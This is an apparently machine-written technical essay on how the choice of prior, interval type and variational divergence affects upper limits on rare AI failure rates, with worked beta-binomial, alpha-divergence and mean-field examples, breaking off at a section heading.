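# Variational approximations and the uncertainty of estimated failure rates for rare AI harms

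## Estimating a rate from almost no failures

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that one trial, such as a response, a task or a mile driven, ends in the harm an evaluator is counting. Evaluators estimate it by running the system many times and counting the failures. This works well for common failures, but the count for rare ones is often zero, which fits a system that never fails about as well as one that fails once in ten thousand trials. The evaluator can still work out how high the rate could be.

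According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand runs per model typically return no failures, which is enough to set an upper limit on the failure rate but not to tell whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. Estimating the rate itself takes many labelled runs, and the number needed is inversely proportional to the rate. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 observed failures, or 100 million labelled runs if the system fails once in a million trials. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as its example of how often an aligned model produces unsafe outputs. Users run more trials than testers can, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that at the present scale of use, events that nobody saw in development are likely to become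 prominent in deployment.

Bayesian statistics combines the test results with a prior, the probability distribution for the failure rate before testing, to produce a posterior, the distribution after testing. For a single rate, this takes a few lines of algebra. For a model with thousands of unknowns, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so analysts often fit a simpler distribution to it as closely as they can. This is called a variational approximation. It may be too narrow, which makes the upper limit on the failure rate too low. Alpha-divergences are a family of measures of mismatch between two distributions, and fitting with some of them makes the approximation cover more of the posterior. The single rate is the place to start because the approximation can be compared with the exact answer.

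### The exact answer for one rate

Suppose that $n$ independent trials, all with the same failure rate $\theta$, produce $k$ failures. The probability of that count is the binomial likelihood:

$$P(k \mid \theta) = \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

The usual prior is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Multiplying it by the likelihood only changes the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution:

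$$\theta \mid k \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k).$$

When the rate is small, $(1-\theta)^n$ is nearly $e^{-n\theta}$, and the posterior is close to a gamma distribution with density proportional to $\theta^{a+k-1}e^{-n\theta}$. The prior's second parameter $b$ no longer appears, and every limit on $\theta$ scales as $1/n$, so doubling the trials halves it.

Now take no failures and a flat prior, $a=b=1$, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The posterior density is $(n+1)(1-\theta)^n$, and the probability that the rate exceeds some value $u$ is $(1-u)^{n+1}$. The 95% upper limit is the value that the rate exceeds with probability 5%:

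$$(1-u)^{n+1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1-0.05^{1/(n+1)} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{3.00}{n}.$$

For 1,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.00299, or about one failure in 335 trials. The same posterior distribution has a much lower mean, one in 1,002, and a still lower median, around one in 1,400. Its most probable value is zero.

The same $3/n$ is known in medicine as the rule of three, where it needs no prior. It is approximately the failure rate at which $n$ trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output. Finding no harm in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, and finding none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. Kaur also calculated how often a system with a known failure rate would pass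 such a test without a failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of doing so on 520 prompts and a 12.2% chance on 2,100. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

### How much the prior matters

Many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior, here Beta(½, ½), to a flat prior because it gives the same answer whether one writes the model in terms of the rate or a transformation such as its logarithm. With no failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit under the Jeffreys prior is $1.92/n$. After 1,000 trials with no failures, this limit is one in 520, more than a third lower than the one in 335 that the flat prior gives for the same data.

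A few failures shrink the disagreement quickly, as the 95% upper limits for small rates show:

| Failures seen | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.92/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 3.91/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 9.8/n |

This happens because, in the gamma form, data with $k=0$ contribute only the factor $e^{-n\theta}$, which makes high rates improbable. The factor $\theta^{a-1}$, which comes from the prior alone, determines how steeply the density rises as $\theta$ approaches zero. A Beta(0.1, 1) prior would lower the limit to roughly $0.6/n$, and an evaluator could make the limit as low as they liked by reducing $a$ further.

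Researchers disagree about which prior an evaluator should use. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) use flat priors throughout *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, so that the width of an interval depends on the test results and not on someone's expectations. They grant that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but warn that the information it needs is typically unavailable or unreliable. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework for AI evaluations, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that a uniform prior is often hard to defend. They recommend mildly informative priors that other researchers can inspect and criticise.

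Luettgau and colleagues have a point, since a flat prior puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, which is implausible for a system close to release. For rare harms, though, this raises the upper limit, which is the safer direction for an error. Evaluators can also avoid choosing a single prior. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) runs its model with a set of priors and gives the lower and upper envelopes of the resulting posteriors. An evaluator with one clean test can do a simple version of this by reporting both upper limits, $1.92/n$ and $3.00/n$.

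### Honest and conservative intervals

A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown rate with a stated posterior probability. A one-sided 95% upper limit has the remaining 5% of the probability above it. The common two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so with a flat prior and no failures in $n$ trials it runs from about $0.025/n$ to $3.69/n$. Its upper end is almost a quarter higher than the one-sided limit, and its lower end excludes zero even though the data do not rule out a rate of zero. Upper limits from two reports are therefore directly comparable only if both reports use the same kind of interval.

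An interval is well calibrated if it contains the true rate as often as its stated probability implies. A conservative interval contains the true rate more often than that, but is wider than necessary. Checking this requires simulation, because the true rate is otherwise unknown. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 data sets for each of four sample sizes from 3 to 100, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

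The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem and was too narrow. With 100 data points, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With no failures, $\hat\theta$ is zero, so the estimated standard error $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$ is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage at every true rate, was conservative. The flat-prior Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the textbook one, had coverage close to the stated level.

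This evidence is weaker than it looks for rare failures. The main experiment drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which guaranteed good average coverage. Hardly any of those rates were near zero. Bowyer and colleagues also tested systems that mostly succeed or mostly fail, and found that Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than the weak baseline set by the textbook interval.

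When failures are rare, coverage can instead be calculated directly. With the flat prior, a test with no failures gives a limit below the true rate only if that rate is above $3/n$, and the probability of seeing no failures is then at most 5%. The flat-prior limit is therefore conservative for small rates, and it is never too low for rates below $3/n$. The Jeffreys limit can be too low more often. If the true rate is $2/n$, the test has no failures 13.5% of the time, and the limit is then $1.92/n$, which is too low. Its coverage at that rate is therefore 86.5% rather than 95%. The Jeffreys limit does reach 95% coverage when averaged over rates drawn from its own prior, but this doesn't guarantee 95% coverage at the rate of the particular system being tested.

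### Why the upper tail decides

If the harm from failures simply added up, the posterior mean would be enough, because multiplying it by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. For a severe harm, though, the people responsible usually want to release the system only if the failure rate is very unlikely to exceed what they can tolerate.

Suppose two systems have gamma posteriors for their failure rates, both with a mean of one failure in 1,000. The first has shape 1 and rate parameter 1,000, which is the result of a flat prior and 1,000 trials without a failure. The second has shape 0.25 and rate parameter 250, so it puts more probability close to zero but also has a longer tail. The probability that the failure rate exceeds 0.5% is 0.7% under the first and 4.7% under the second. A rule that allows at most a 1% chance of exceeding that level would pass the first system and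 stop the second, even though their means are the same.

Thresholds on point estimates have the same problem. Luettgau and colleagues describe a benchmark on which a score of 25% would count as dangerous, and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. Only the spread of the posterior can help in such a case.

Kaur relates the amount of evidence needed for release to the stakes. Let $L$ be the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before testing, that the system is unsafe. Release makes sense only if a test with no failures multiplies those odds by $1/(L\,O_0)$ or less. If a regulator starts at even odds and sets $L$ at 100, the odds must fall by a factor of at least 100. When the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe rate, this takes 915 prompts without a failure for an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, and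 92,097 for 0.01%.

More severe harms also call for a limit further into the tail of the posterior. With a flat prior and no failures, the 99% limit is $4.6/n$ and the 99.9% limit is $6.9/n$. An approximation that is accurate in the middle of the posterior may be poor in the tail.

### Sampling and variational inference

The algebra worked because a beta prior and a binomial likelihood give a beta posterior. In general, the posterior is the likelihood times the prior, divided by a constant that makes the total probability equal one. That constant is an integral over every unknown in the model. With up to three unknowns, a computer can evaluate it on a grid. At 200 points per unknown, a grid for three unknowns has 8 million points, which takes only moments for a simple model. With 50 unknowns, the same grid would have $200^{50}$ points, too many for any computer to evaluate.

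Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, avoids the integral by drawing samples. In its simplest form, the sampler starts from some set of values for the unknowns, proposes a small random move, and computes likelihood times prior at both places. It always accepts a move to a more probable place, and accepts a move to a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new result to the old. The integral cancels in that ratio, so it never has to be computed. Over many steps, the share of samples in any region converges to the posterior probability of that region. MCMC is exact in the sense that more computing brings it as close to the true posterior as one likes, provided the chain explores all of it. Estimating the tail takes the most samples, because few of them fall there. Even if 8,000 draws were independent, about 400 would lie above the 95% limit but only about 8 above the 99.9%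 limit.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The analyst first chooses a family of manageable distributions, such as independent normal distributions for the logarithms of the rates. The analyst then chooses a divergence, a number that measures how far a member $q$ of that family is from the posterior $p$. An optimizer adjusts the means and spreads of $q$ until the divergence stops falling. The optimizer does not need the posterior's normalizing constant, which is the same for every $q$ and so does not affect which one is best.

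A variational approximation is usually much faster to compute than a long MCMC run, but it has an error that more computing does not remove, because even the best member of the chosen family may fit the posterior $p$ badly. The standard divergence also penalises the approximation $q$ far more for putting probability where $p$ has little than for leaving out places where $p$ has some, so the fit tends to be too narrow.

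MCMC is slower than variational approximation, but it often takes only seconds on models of moderate size. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) timed samplers written by an AI against reference samplers on a range of standard models. On a model of answers to a law-school admission test, which has the same structure as many AI benchmarks, the two samplers took 2.3 and 10.5 seconds. The slowest reference run on the paper's time-series and mechanistic models took just under 20 minutes.

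### When an approximation is needed

Several recent frameworks for AI evaluation need neither method for their basic results. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each prompt its own failure or success rate, with its own beta posterior. From these they calculate summaries such as the probability that the least reliably refused of 100 harmful prompts gets past a model's safeguards. Some of these summaries have a closed form, and they estimate the others by drawing from the beta distributions. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) takes the same approach to graded answers, using a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta to more than two outcomes. It also gets its means and credible intervals from formulas.

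Bowyer and colleagues use the exact beta posterior for independent questions. For clustered questions, they draw values of the unknowns from the prior and weight each draw by how well it predicts the data. This takes very little compute and works well enough for benchmarks with mid-range scores, but it works poorly for rare failures. With 1,000 trials without a failure and a flat prior on a single rate, 10,000 such draws are worth only about 20 draws from the posterior, because nearly all of them are rates too high to fit the data. Using a fine grid of small rates is more accurate and just as fast.

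Having many harm categories doesn't on its own make an approximation necessary either. If twenty categories are unrelated, each has its own beta posterior. Even if their rates come from a shared beta distribution with unknown parameters, each rate can be integrated out with a formula, so the grid only has to cover the two shared parameters.

The formulas stop working once the failure probability depends on a sum of effects, such as one for the system, one for the prompt and one for the language. Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model, and official bodies are starting to use it. In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which demonstrates such models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages for performance on the wider population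 of similar questions, but they required more assumptions.

HiBayES fits models of this kind by MCMC with the No-U-Turn sampler, which uses the slope of the posterior to make long, efficient moves. By default, the analyst runs four chains, discards the first 2,000 steps of each as warm-up, keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000, and then checks that the chains agree. Luettgau and colleagues used HiBayES on 11,650 results from four models on 165 agent tasks, with a separate effect for every task. A later comparison using the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that the estimated benefit of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than under a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used the same kind of sampler for its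 hierarchical models, which include an effect for each participant's skill.

Other groups avoid Bayesian inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses frequentist methods in its evalstats package, though it describes Bayesian ones as more principled for small samples. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, model success rates across tasks with a mixture of beta distributions, but fit it by maximum likelihood and compute intervals from a normal approximation. With 30 tasks and five trials each, their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the reference value for all 20 models they tested. Those tests covered ordinary success rates. Bowyer and colleagues found symmetric normal intervals of this kind inadequate when there are almost no failures.

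That leaves very large models. An item response model gives each AI system a set of abilities, and each question a difficulty and a sensitivity to each ability. With five abilities, a test of 1,000 questions has more than 5,000 unknowns. A model that predicts failure from the text of a prompt may add a coefficient for each of several hundred text features. MCMC can still work at this size, but the runs get long, so an evaluator who must refit the model for every new system has good reason to want a faster method. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) puts a normal distribution around the best-fitting values of the last layer of a neural item response model, and finds that most pairs of AI systems on a standard leaderboard are statistically indistinguishable.

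Variational inference is also used where the need for it is less obvious. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it for a robustness check with one random effect per scientific paper, a model that MCMC could probably have fitted easily. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it to fit a five-dimensional item response model and keeps only the posterior means. A variational fit can get the centre of a posterior about right while getting its width wrong, which may matter little for comparing detectors but does matter for an upper limit on the rate of a rare harm, because that limit depends on the width.

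## What changes when the divergence changes

The width of a variational approximation depends partly on which divergence the analyst minimizes. Most analysts use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities. Its value changes when the two distributions trade places, so it comes in two versions. With $p$ for the posterior and $q$ for the approximation, they are

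$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(\theta)\,\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

Standard variational inference minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. The forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$. Both are zero when $q$ and $p$ are identical and positive otherwise. Reverse KL is much easier to work with because it is an average over $q$, which a computer can sample from, whereas forward KL is an average over the posterior $p$, which the analyst cannot compute.

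### The cost of missing a region

Suppose a range of failure rates holds 10% of the posterior's probability but only 0.1% of the approximation's, and both distributions have the same shape within it. The range contributes $0.1 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.46$ to forward KL and $0.001 \times \ln(1/100) \approx -0.005$ to reverse KL. If the approximation instead puts 10% of its probability where the posterior has 0.1%, the range contributes about 0.46 to reverse KL and −0.005 to forward KL.

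Minimizing reverse KL keeps $q$ out of regions where $p$ is small, even if $q$ then misses regions where $p$ is large. This is usually called mode-seeking, because $q$ tends to settle on one peak, or mode, of the posterior. Minimizing forward KL is called mass-covering, because it spreads $q$ over all the regions where $p$ is large, along with any regions between them where $p$ is small.

The alpha-divergence joins the two. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, writes it as

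$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\int \Big[\alpha\,p(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,q(\theta)-p(\theta)^{\alpha}q(\theta)^{1-\alpha}\Big]d\theta .$$

The divergence approaches reverse KL as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and forward KL as $\alpha$ goes to 1. For values in between, it gives a finite penalty to each kind of mistake. Where $q$ is zero, the integrand, including the factor in front, equals $p/(1-\alpha)$, which is the penalty for leaving out a region that $p$ covers. Where $p$ is zero, it equals $q/\alpha$, the penalty for covering a region that should be empty. At $\alpha=0.5$, both penalties are twice the probability involved. At $\alpha=0.9$, the penalty for an omission is ten times the missing probability, while the penalty for covering an empty region is only about 1.1 times the surplus. The penalty for an omission grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, as does the penalty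 for covering an empty region as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

The effect also appears in the gradient that the optimizer uses to adjust $q$. In the formulas that Regli and Silva (2018) derive in *Alpha-Beta Divergence For Variational Inference*, the gradient weights each point in proportion to $(p/q)^\alpha$, in the numbering used here. If the posterior density is 100 times the approximation's at some point, that factor is 10 at $\alpha=0.5$, 100 at $\alpha=1$ and 10,000 at $\alpha=2$. A large alpha therefore pulls $q$ strongly towards regions where its density is too low. It also lets a few sampled points dominate the gradient, and Bamler, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Tightening Bounds for Variational Inference by Revisiting Perturbation Theory* that alpha-divergence fits converged slowly for this reason.

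### A posterior with two peaks

Two-peaked posteriors can easily arise in safety testing. Suppose that after testing, an evaluator is 90% sure that a system has no hidden fault, in which case it fails about once in 100,000 trials. If it does have a fault, it fails about once in 1,000 trials. Let the posterior for the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate be a mixture of two normal curves, centred at −5 and −3, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 each. The exact 95% upper limit is then one failure in 1,000 trials, because half of the smaller peak, or 5% of the total probability, lies above that rate.

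Fitting a single normal curve to this posterior gives quite different limits:

| Fit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reverse KL | 1 in 32,000 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1 in 31,000 |
| Forward KL | 1 in 5,000 |

The reverse-KL curve sits on the larger peak and leaves out the fault. Leaving it out adds only $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ to the divergence, much less than spreading probability across the gap would add. A second, worse solution sits on the smaller peak. An optimizer that starts nearby can get stuck there and give a limit of one in 320, a hundred times higher than the larger peak gives with the same data and model.

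Moving to $\alpha=0.5$ barely helps. Minka explains that approximations fitted with divergences between the two KLs tend to cover several peaks but leave out those too far from the main mass, and that alpha determines the cutoff distance. In Minka's example, a tall narrow peak beside a short wide one, the fitted curve changes most around $\alpha=0.5$.

Mass-covering does not by itself make a limit conservative. Forward KL covers both peaks, yet its limit is still five times too low. With a normal curve, minimizing forward KL means matching the posterior's mean and standard deviation, which do not determine the 95% point of a lopsided posterior. If the two peaks were equally likely, the same method would give a limit that is too high, one in 190 when the exact limit is one in 410.

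### Two peaks and more than one parameter

A further obstacle arises with several parameters, even if the curve for each parameter can have any number of peaks. Many approximations are factorized, meaning that $q$ treats the parameters as independent. Suppose the posterior has one peak where both parameters are low and another where both are high. A factorized $q$ that gives some probability to each peak must also give some to the combinations of one low and one high parameter, where the posterior has almost none. Reverse KL penalizes this heavily.

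Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* that if two coordinates separate the peaks well enough, every factorized $q$ that minimizes reverse KL puts nearly all its probability on one peak. For two equally likely round peaks with unit standard deviation, centred at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), their bound leaves at most 1.8% for the other peak. A better optimizer would not help, because the best fit itself has this property. They also show that when the peaks are completely separate and each is itself factorized, the fit goes to whichever peak has more than half the probability, so raising a peak's weight from 49% to 51% moves the whole fit to that peak. In that case, the fit would give no probability to a fault that has a 10% chance.

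Minka solved a small case exactly for every $\alpha$. It has two binary unknowns, which are both 0 with probability 25% and both 1 with probability 75%. For any $\alpha$ up to 0.5, the best factorized fit gives the value 0 no probability. It gives 3.6% at $\alpha=0.6$, 16% at $\alpha=0.75$ and the correct 25% at $\alpha=1$, the forward-KL fit. But the forward-KL fit also puts 37.5% of its probability on combinations in which the two unknowns disagree, which have zero probability under the posterior.

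### Papers number alpha in opposite directions

Papers use different alpha scales, so it helps to check which way a paper's scale runs before reusing its values. *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (Li and Turner, 2016) puts $q$ before $p$ in the divergence and places reverse KL at 1, while values near 0 give the forward-KL solution. Amari's older convention, which Li and Turner list in an appendix, runs from −1 to 1. Everything below follows Minka's convention, as does *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024).

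| Convention | Reverse KL | Halfway | Forward KL | To get Minka's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minka | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | leave as it is |
| Margossian and colleagues | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | leave as it is |
| Li and Turner | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | subtract from 1 |
| Amari | −1 | 0 | 1 | add 1, then halve |

These papers also scale the divergence differently, and some take a logarithm, but this does not change which $q$ is best once the alphas are matched. When alpha is exactly 0, Li and Turner's objective has the same value for every $q$ that covers the whole range, so in their scheme the analyst can only approach forward KL as a limit. Their negative alphas correspond to values above 1 here. Bamler and colleagues and Regli and Silva use a Rényi alpha that runs in the same direction as Li and Turner's.

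### What a factorized fit can get right

Even if the posterior has only one peak, a factorized approximation has to get something wrong about its spread. Margossian and colleagues consider three measures of the spread of several parameters at once. The marginal variances are the variances of the individual parameters, which are on the diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The marginal precisions are the diagonal entries of the inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$. For a normal distribution, one divided by a parameter's precision is the variance that would remain if all the other parameters were known. The generalized variance is the determinant $|\Sigma|$, which measures the volume that the distribution takes up.

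Their impossibility theorem states that if the parameters are correlated, a factorized $q$ can match at most one of these three. It holds even if the posterior is not normal, and regardless of how the analyst finds $q$.

The proof needs only Hadamard's inequality and the law of total variance. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a covariance matrix is smaller than the product of its diagonal entries unless all the correlations are zero. For a factorized $q$ the determinant equals that product, so a $q$ with the right variances has too large a generalized variance. The same inequality applied to $\Sigma^{-1}$ shows that a $q$ with the right precisions has too small a generalized variance. The law of total variance splits a parameter's variance into the part that would remain if the other parameters were known and the part that knowing them would remove. If the parameters are correlated,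 the second part is positive for at least one of them, so that parameter's variance is larger than one over its precision. In a factorized $q$ the variance always equals one over the precision, so $q$ cannot match both.

The smallest example has two normally distributed parameters, each with variance 1, and a correlation of $r$ between them. By symmetry, the best factorized fit gives both the same variance $v$. When $r=0.9$, matching the marginal variances gives $v=1$, and matching the precisions gives $v=1-r^2=0.19$. The generalized variance is 0.19 for the original distribution and $v^2$ for the fit, so matching it gives $v\approx0.44$.

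### The fitted variance rises with alpha

Which of these the analyst gets depends on the divergence. When $p$ and $q$ are both normal, Margossian and colleagues show that all the alpha-divergences from reverse to forward KL get the means right, and that the fitted variances, which form a diagonal matrix $\Psi$, satisfy

$$\Psi_{ii}=\Big[\big(\alpha\,\Sigma^{-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\Psi^{-1}\big)^{-1}\Big]_{ii}.$$

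The matrix inside the brackets is the covariance of a compromise between the posterior and the approximation, proportional to $p^{\alpha}q^{1-\alpha}$. The fit is best when its own variances agree with those of the compromise. For the two-parameter example, this equation reduces to a quadratic:

$$\alpha v^2+(1-2\alpha)\,v-(1-\alpha)(1-r^2)=0 .$$

Reverse KL ($\alpha=0$) gives $v=1-r^2$, which matches the precisions. Forward KL ($\alpha=1$) gives $v=1$, which matches the variances. Halfway between them, $\alpha=0.5$ gives $v=\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which matches the generalized variance. With $r=0.9$, $v$ is 0.19 at $\alpha=0$, 0.44 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1 at $\alpha=1$.

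The ordering theorem of Margossian and colleagues extends this to any number of normally distributed parameters. As alpha rises from reverse to forward KL, no fitted variance falls, and the variance of every parameter correlated with another rises. Their proof is by contradiction. If some variance stopped rising, there would be a first alpha at which it did. With $\Psi$ held fixed at its value there, the compromise's variance for that parameter is a convex function of the weight on the posterior. As the weight increases from zero, this variance starts at the fitted value, falls at first, and returns to the fitted value when the weight reaches alpha, so by convexity it must be rising at that point. The other fitted variances have not yet begun to fall, so they cannot cancel this rise. The fitted variance is therefore still rising at that alpha, which contradicts the assumption.

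The theorem also covers two score-based divergences, which compare the slopes of the log densities. They fall at opposite ends of the ordering, outside the two KL divergences, and can give a variance of zero or infinity when three or more parameters are strongly correlated.

Since the variances rise steadily, exactly one alpha between 0 and 1 matches the generalized variance, but its value depends on the posterior. For two parameters with equal variances, it is 0.5 whatever the correlation. When every pair of parameters has a correlation of 0.9, it is about 0.58 for three parameters and 0.74 for ten. An analyst would have to know the correlations to choose alpha, and would then hardly need a factorized approximation. The theorem also applies only to normal posteriors, and the ordering of individual variances did not hold in some of the same researchers' tests on hierarchical models.

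### A failure rate made of two parts

An evaluator often needs the variance of a combination of parameters rather than of a single one. Suppose a system causes harm only when it meets a certain trigger. The failure rate is then the chance of meeting the trigger times the chance of harm given the trigger. Let the two parameters above be the natural logs of these chances, so that their sum is the log failure rate. The sum has variance $2+2r$, but a factorized fit gives it variance $2v$. The upper limit on the failure rate is the median times $e^{1.645\,s}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the sum.

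If $r=0.9$, the exact 95% limit is 24.7 times the median. If $r=-0.9$, it is only 2.1 times the median. The quadratic for $v$ contains $r$ only as $r^2$, so the fits are the same in both cases:

| Fit | $v$ | Limit as a multiple of the median | Chance that the rate is higher, $r=0.9$ | Chance that the rate is higher, $r=-0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 2.8 | 30% | 1.2% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.44 | 4.6 | 22% | 0.03% |
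| Forward KL | 1 | 10.2 | 12% | 0.00001% |

All the chances in the last two columns should be 5%. With a positive correlation, all three limits are too low, and even forward KL, which matches the variance of each part exactly, gives a limit less than half the correct one. With a negative correlation, all three limits are too high, and reverse KL is now the closest.

Going beyond forward KL doesn't solve this. At $\alpha=2$ the multiple is 16.2. Li and Turner's closed-form solution for two parameters implies that $v$ approaches $1+|r|$ as alpha goes to infinity, and the multiple reaches 24.7 only then. If the correlation is negative, that same fit gives a limit twelve times too high. No alpha is right for both signs, because the factorized fit contains no information about the sign. The multiple also depends on how alpha is numbered, since an alpha of 0.9 gives 9.2 in Minka's convention but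 2.9 in software that follows Li and Turner.

In practice, the correlation between the chance of the trigger and the chance of harm given the trigger could plausibly be negative or positive. Tests of the whole system mostly constrain the product of the two chances, so if the trigger is more common than expected, harm given the trigger must be rarer, and the correlation is negative. The correlation can be positive when the evaluator estimates the two chances separately but with a shared source of error. For example, an automated judge that overlooks subtle cases would make both estimates too low.

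### Too wide where the data are, too narrow elsewhere

The negative case goes against the usual warning that reverse KL gives intervals that are too narrow. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that it is not an isolated case. They study linear regression with normal noise, where the exact posterior is available, and look at the variance of the model's predictions rather than its parameters. A factorized reverse-KL fit overstates the predictive variance in the direction that the data determine most precisely, unless the fit is exact there.

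The ratios of fitted to exact variance along the posterior's principal directions always average 1, so a fit that is too narrow in some directions must be too wide in others. In the example with $r=-0.9$, the fitted variance is 1.9 times the exact one for the sum of the parameters, which is well measured, and 0.1 times the exact one for their difference, which is badly measured.

Their main theorem concerns predictions for inputs like those in the training data. If the prior gives every parameter the same variance $\tau^2$ independently, the average predictive variance of the fit over $N$ training inputs is at least that of the exact posterior. The gap has a simple form, which follows from their lemmas:

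$$\text{average excess in predictive variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N\tau^2}\Big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-\operatorname{tr}\Psi\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the variances of all the parameters. The bracket is the total by which the fit understates those variances. So understating the variance of the parameters is exactly what makes the predictions too uncertain on familiar inputs.

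Suppose a model predicts the log failure rate from two features of a prompt, say role-play and a rare language, and that every test prompt had either both features or neither. The tests then measure the combined effect of the features but not how it divides between them. With $r=-0.9$ again and these effects as the only uncertainty, the exact limit for prompts with both features is 2.1 times the median, and reverse KL gives 2.8, which is a little too cautious. For prompts with only one feature, the exact limit is 5.2 times the median, and reverse KL gives 2.0, which is much too low. Users will send prompts of this kind, even though the testers did not. Forward KL gives the correct 5.2 for one feature but 10.2 for both, nearly five times the exact multiple.

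With many parameters, the excess uncertainty on familiar inputs can get so large that the data seem to have had no effect. A parameter's fitted precision is a weighted average of the precisions in all the principal directions, so information about a single direction gets diluted. Suppose the prior variance is 1 in every direction, and the data reduce it to 0.01 in one direction that involves all the parameters equally. Reverse KL gives a variance of 0.02 in that direction with two parameters, and 0.91 with 1,024. If a log failure rate lies along that direction, the 95% limit on the rate should be 1.2 times the median, but the 1,024-parameter fit gives 4.8, close to the 5.2 that the prior gives without data. In a simulation with 1,024 parameters, Odgers and colleagues also found that the fitted prediction was almost indistinguishable from the prior. A larger alpha would widen the prediction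 further.

Odgers and colleagues also tried multiplying all the fitted variances by a constant, called the temperature. On standard regression data sets, with 500 parameters, the temperature that best matched the exact predictions was below 1 for familiar inputs. It was always higher for unfamiliar ones, and often above 1. In the two-feature example, the temperature would have to be 0.53 for prompts with both features and 5.3 for prompts with one, so no single correction works for both. The proofs apply to linear models with normal noise, not to counts of rare failures, whose posteriors can be strongly skewed. Outside linear models, they offer only a preliminary check on two small neural networks, in which the larger network had the wider intervals.

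### Keeping the correlation

The errors in the two-parameter example disappear if the analyst fits the factorized distribution to the sum and difference of the two parameters instead. The sum and difference are independent when the variances are equal, so the fit is exact and every alpha gives the same correct limit. Sheng and colleagues automate this by letting the optimizer rotate the axes while it fits a factorized distribution. In their experiments, this helped the fit cover both peaks of two-peaked posteriors.

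For a normal posterior, fitting a rotation as well means estimating the whole covariance matrix, which has about 12.5 million separate entries when there are 5,000 unknowns. In *Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas*, Griesbauer, Rønneberg and colleagues (2026) seek a compromise. They start from a factorized approximation and add dependence between pairs of parameters in stages, stopping when the newest links are close to independence. They prove that reverse KL cannot recover the correct dependence parameters in this scheme, so they minimize a Rényi divergence with a low alpha, which is close to forward KL in the Li and Turner numbering they use.

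## Choosing the scale and the tail shape of the approximation

A normal approximation can give a badly wrong upper limit even for a single failure rate, where there are no correlations to lose, because the posterior after a test without failures is far from normal. The limit comes out too high or too low depending on whether the analyst fits the normal curve to the rate or to its logarithm.

### Normal fits after a test without failures

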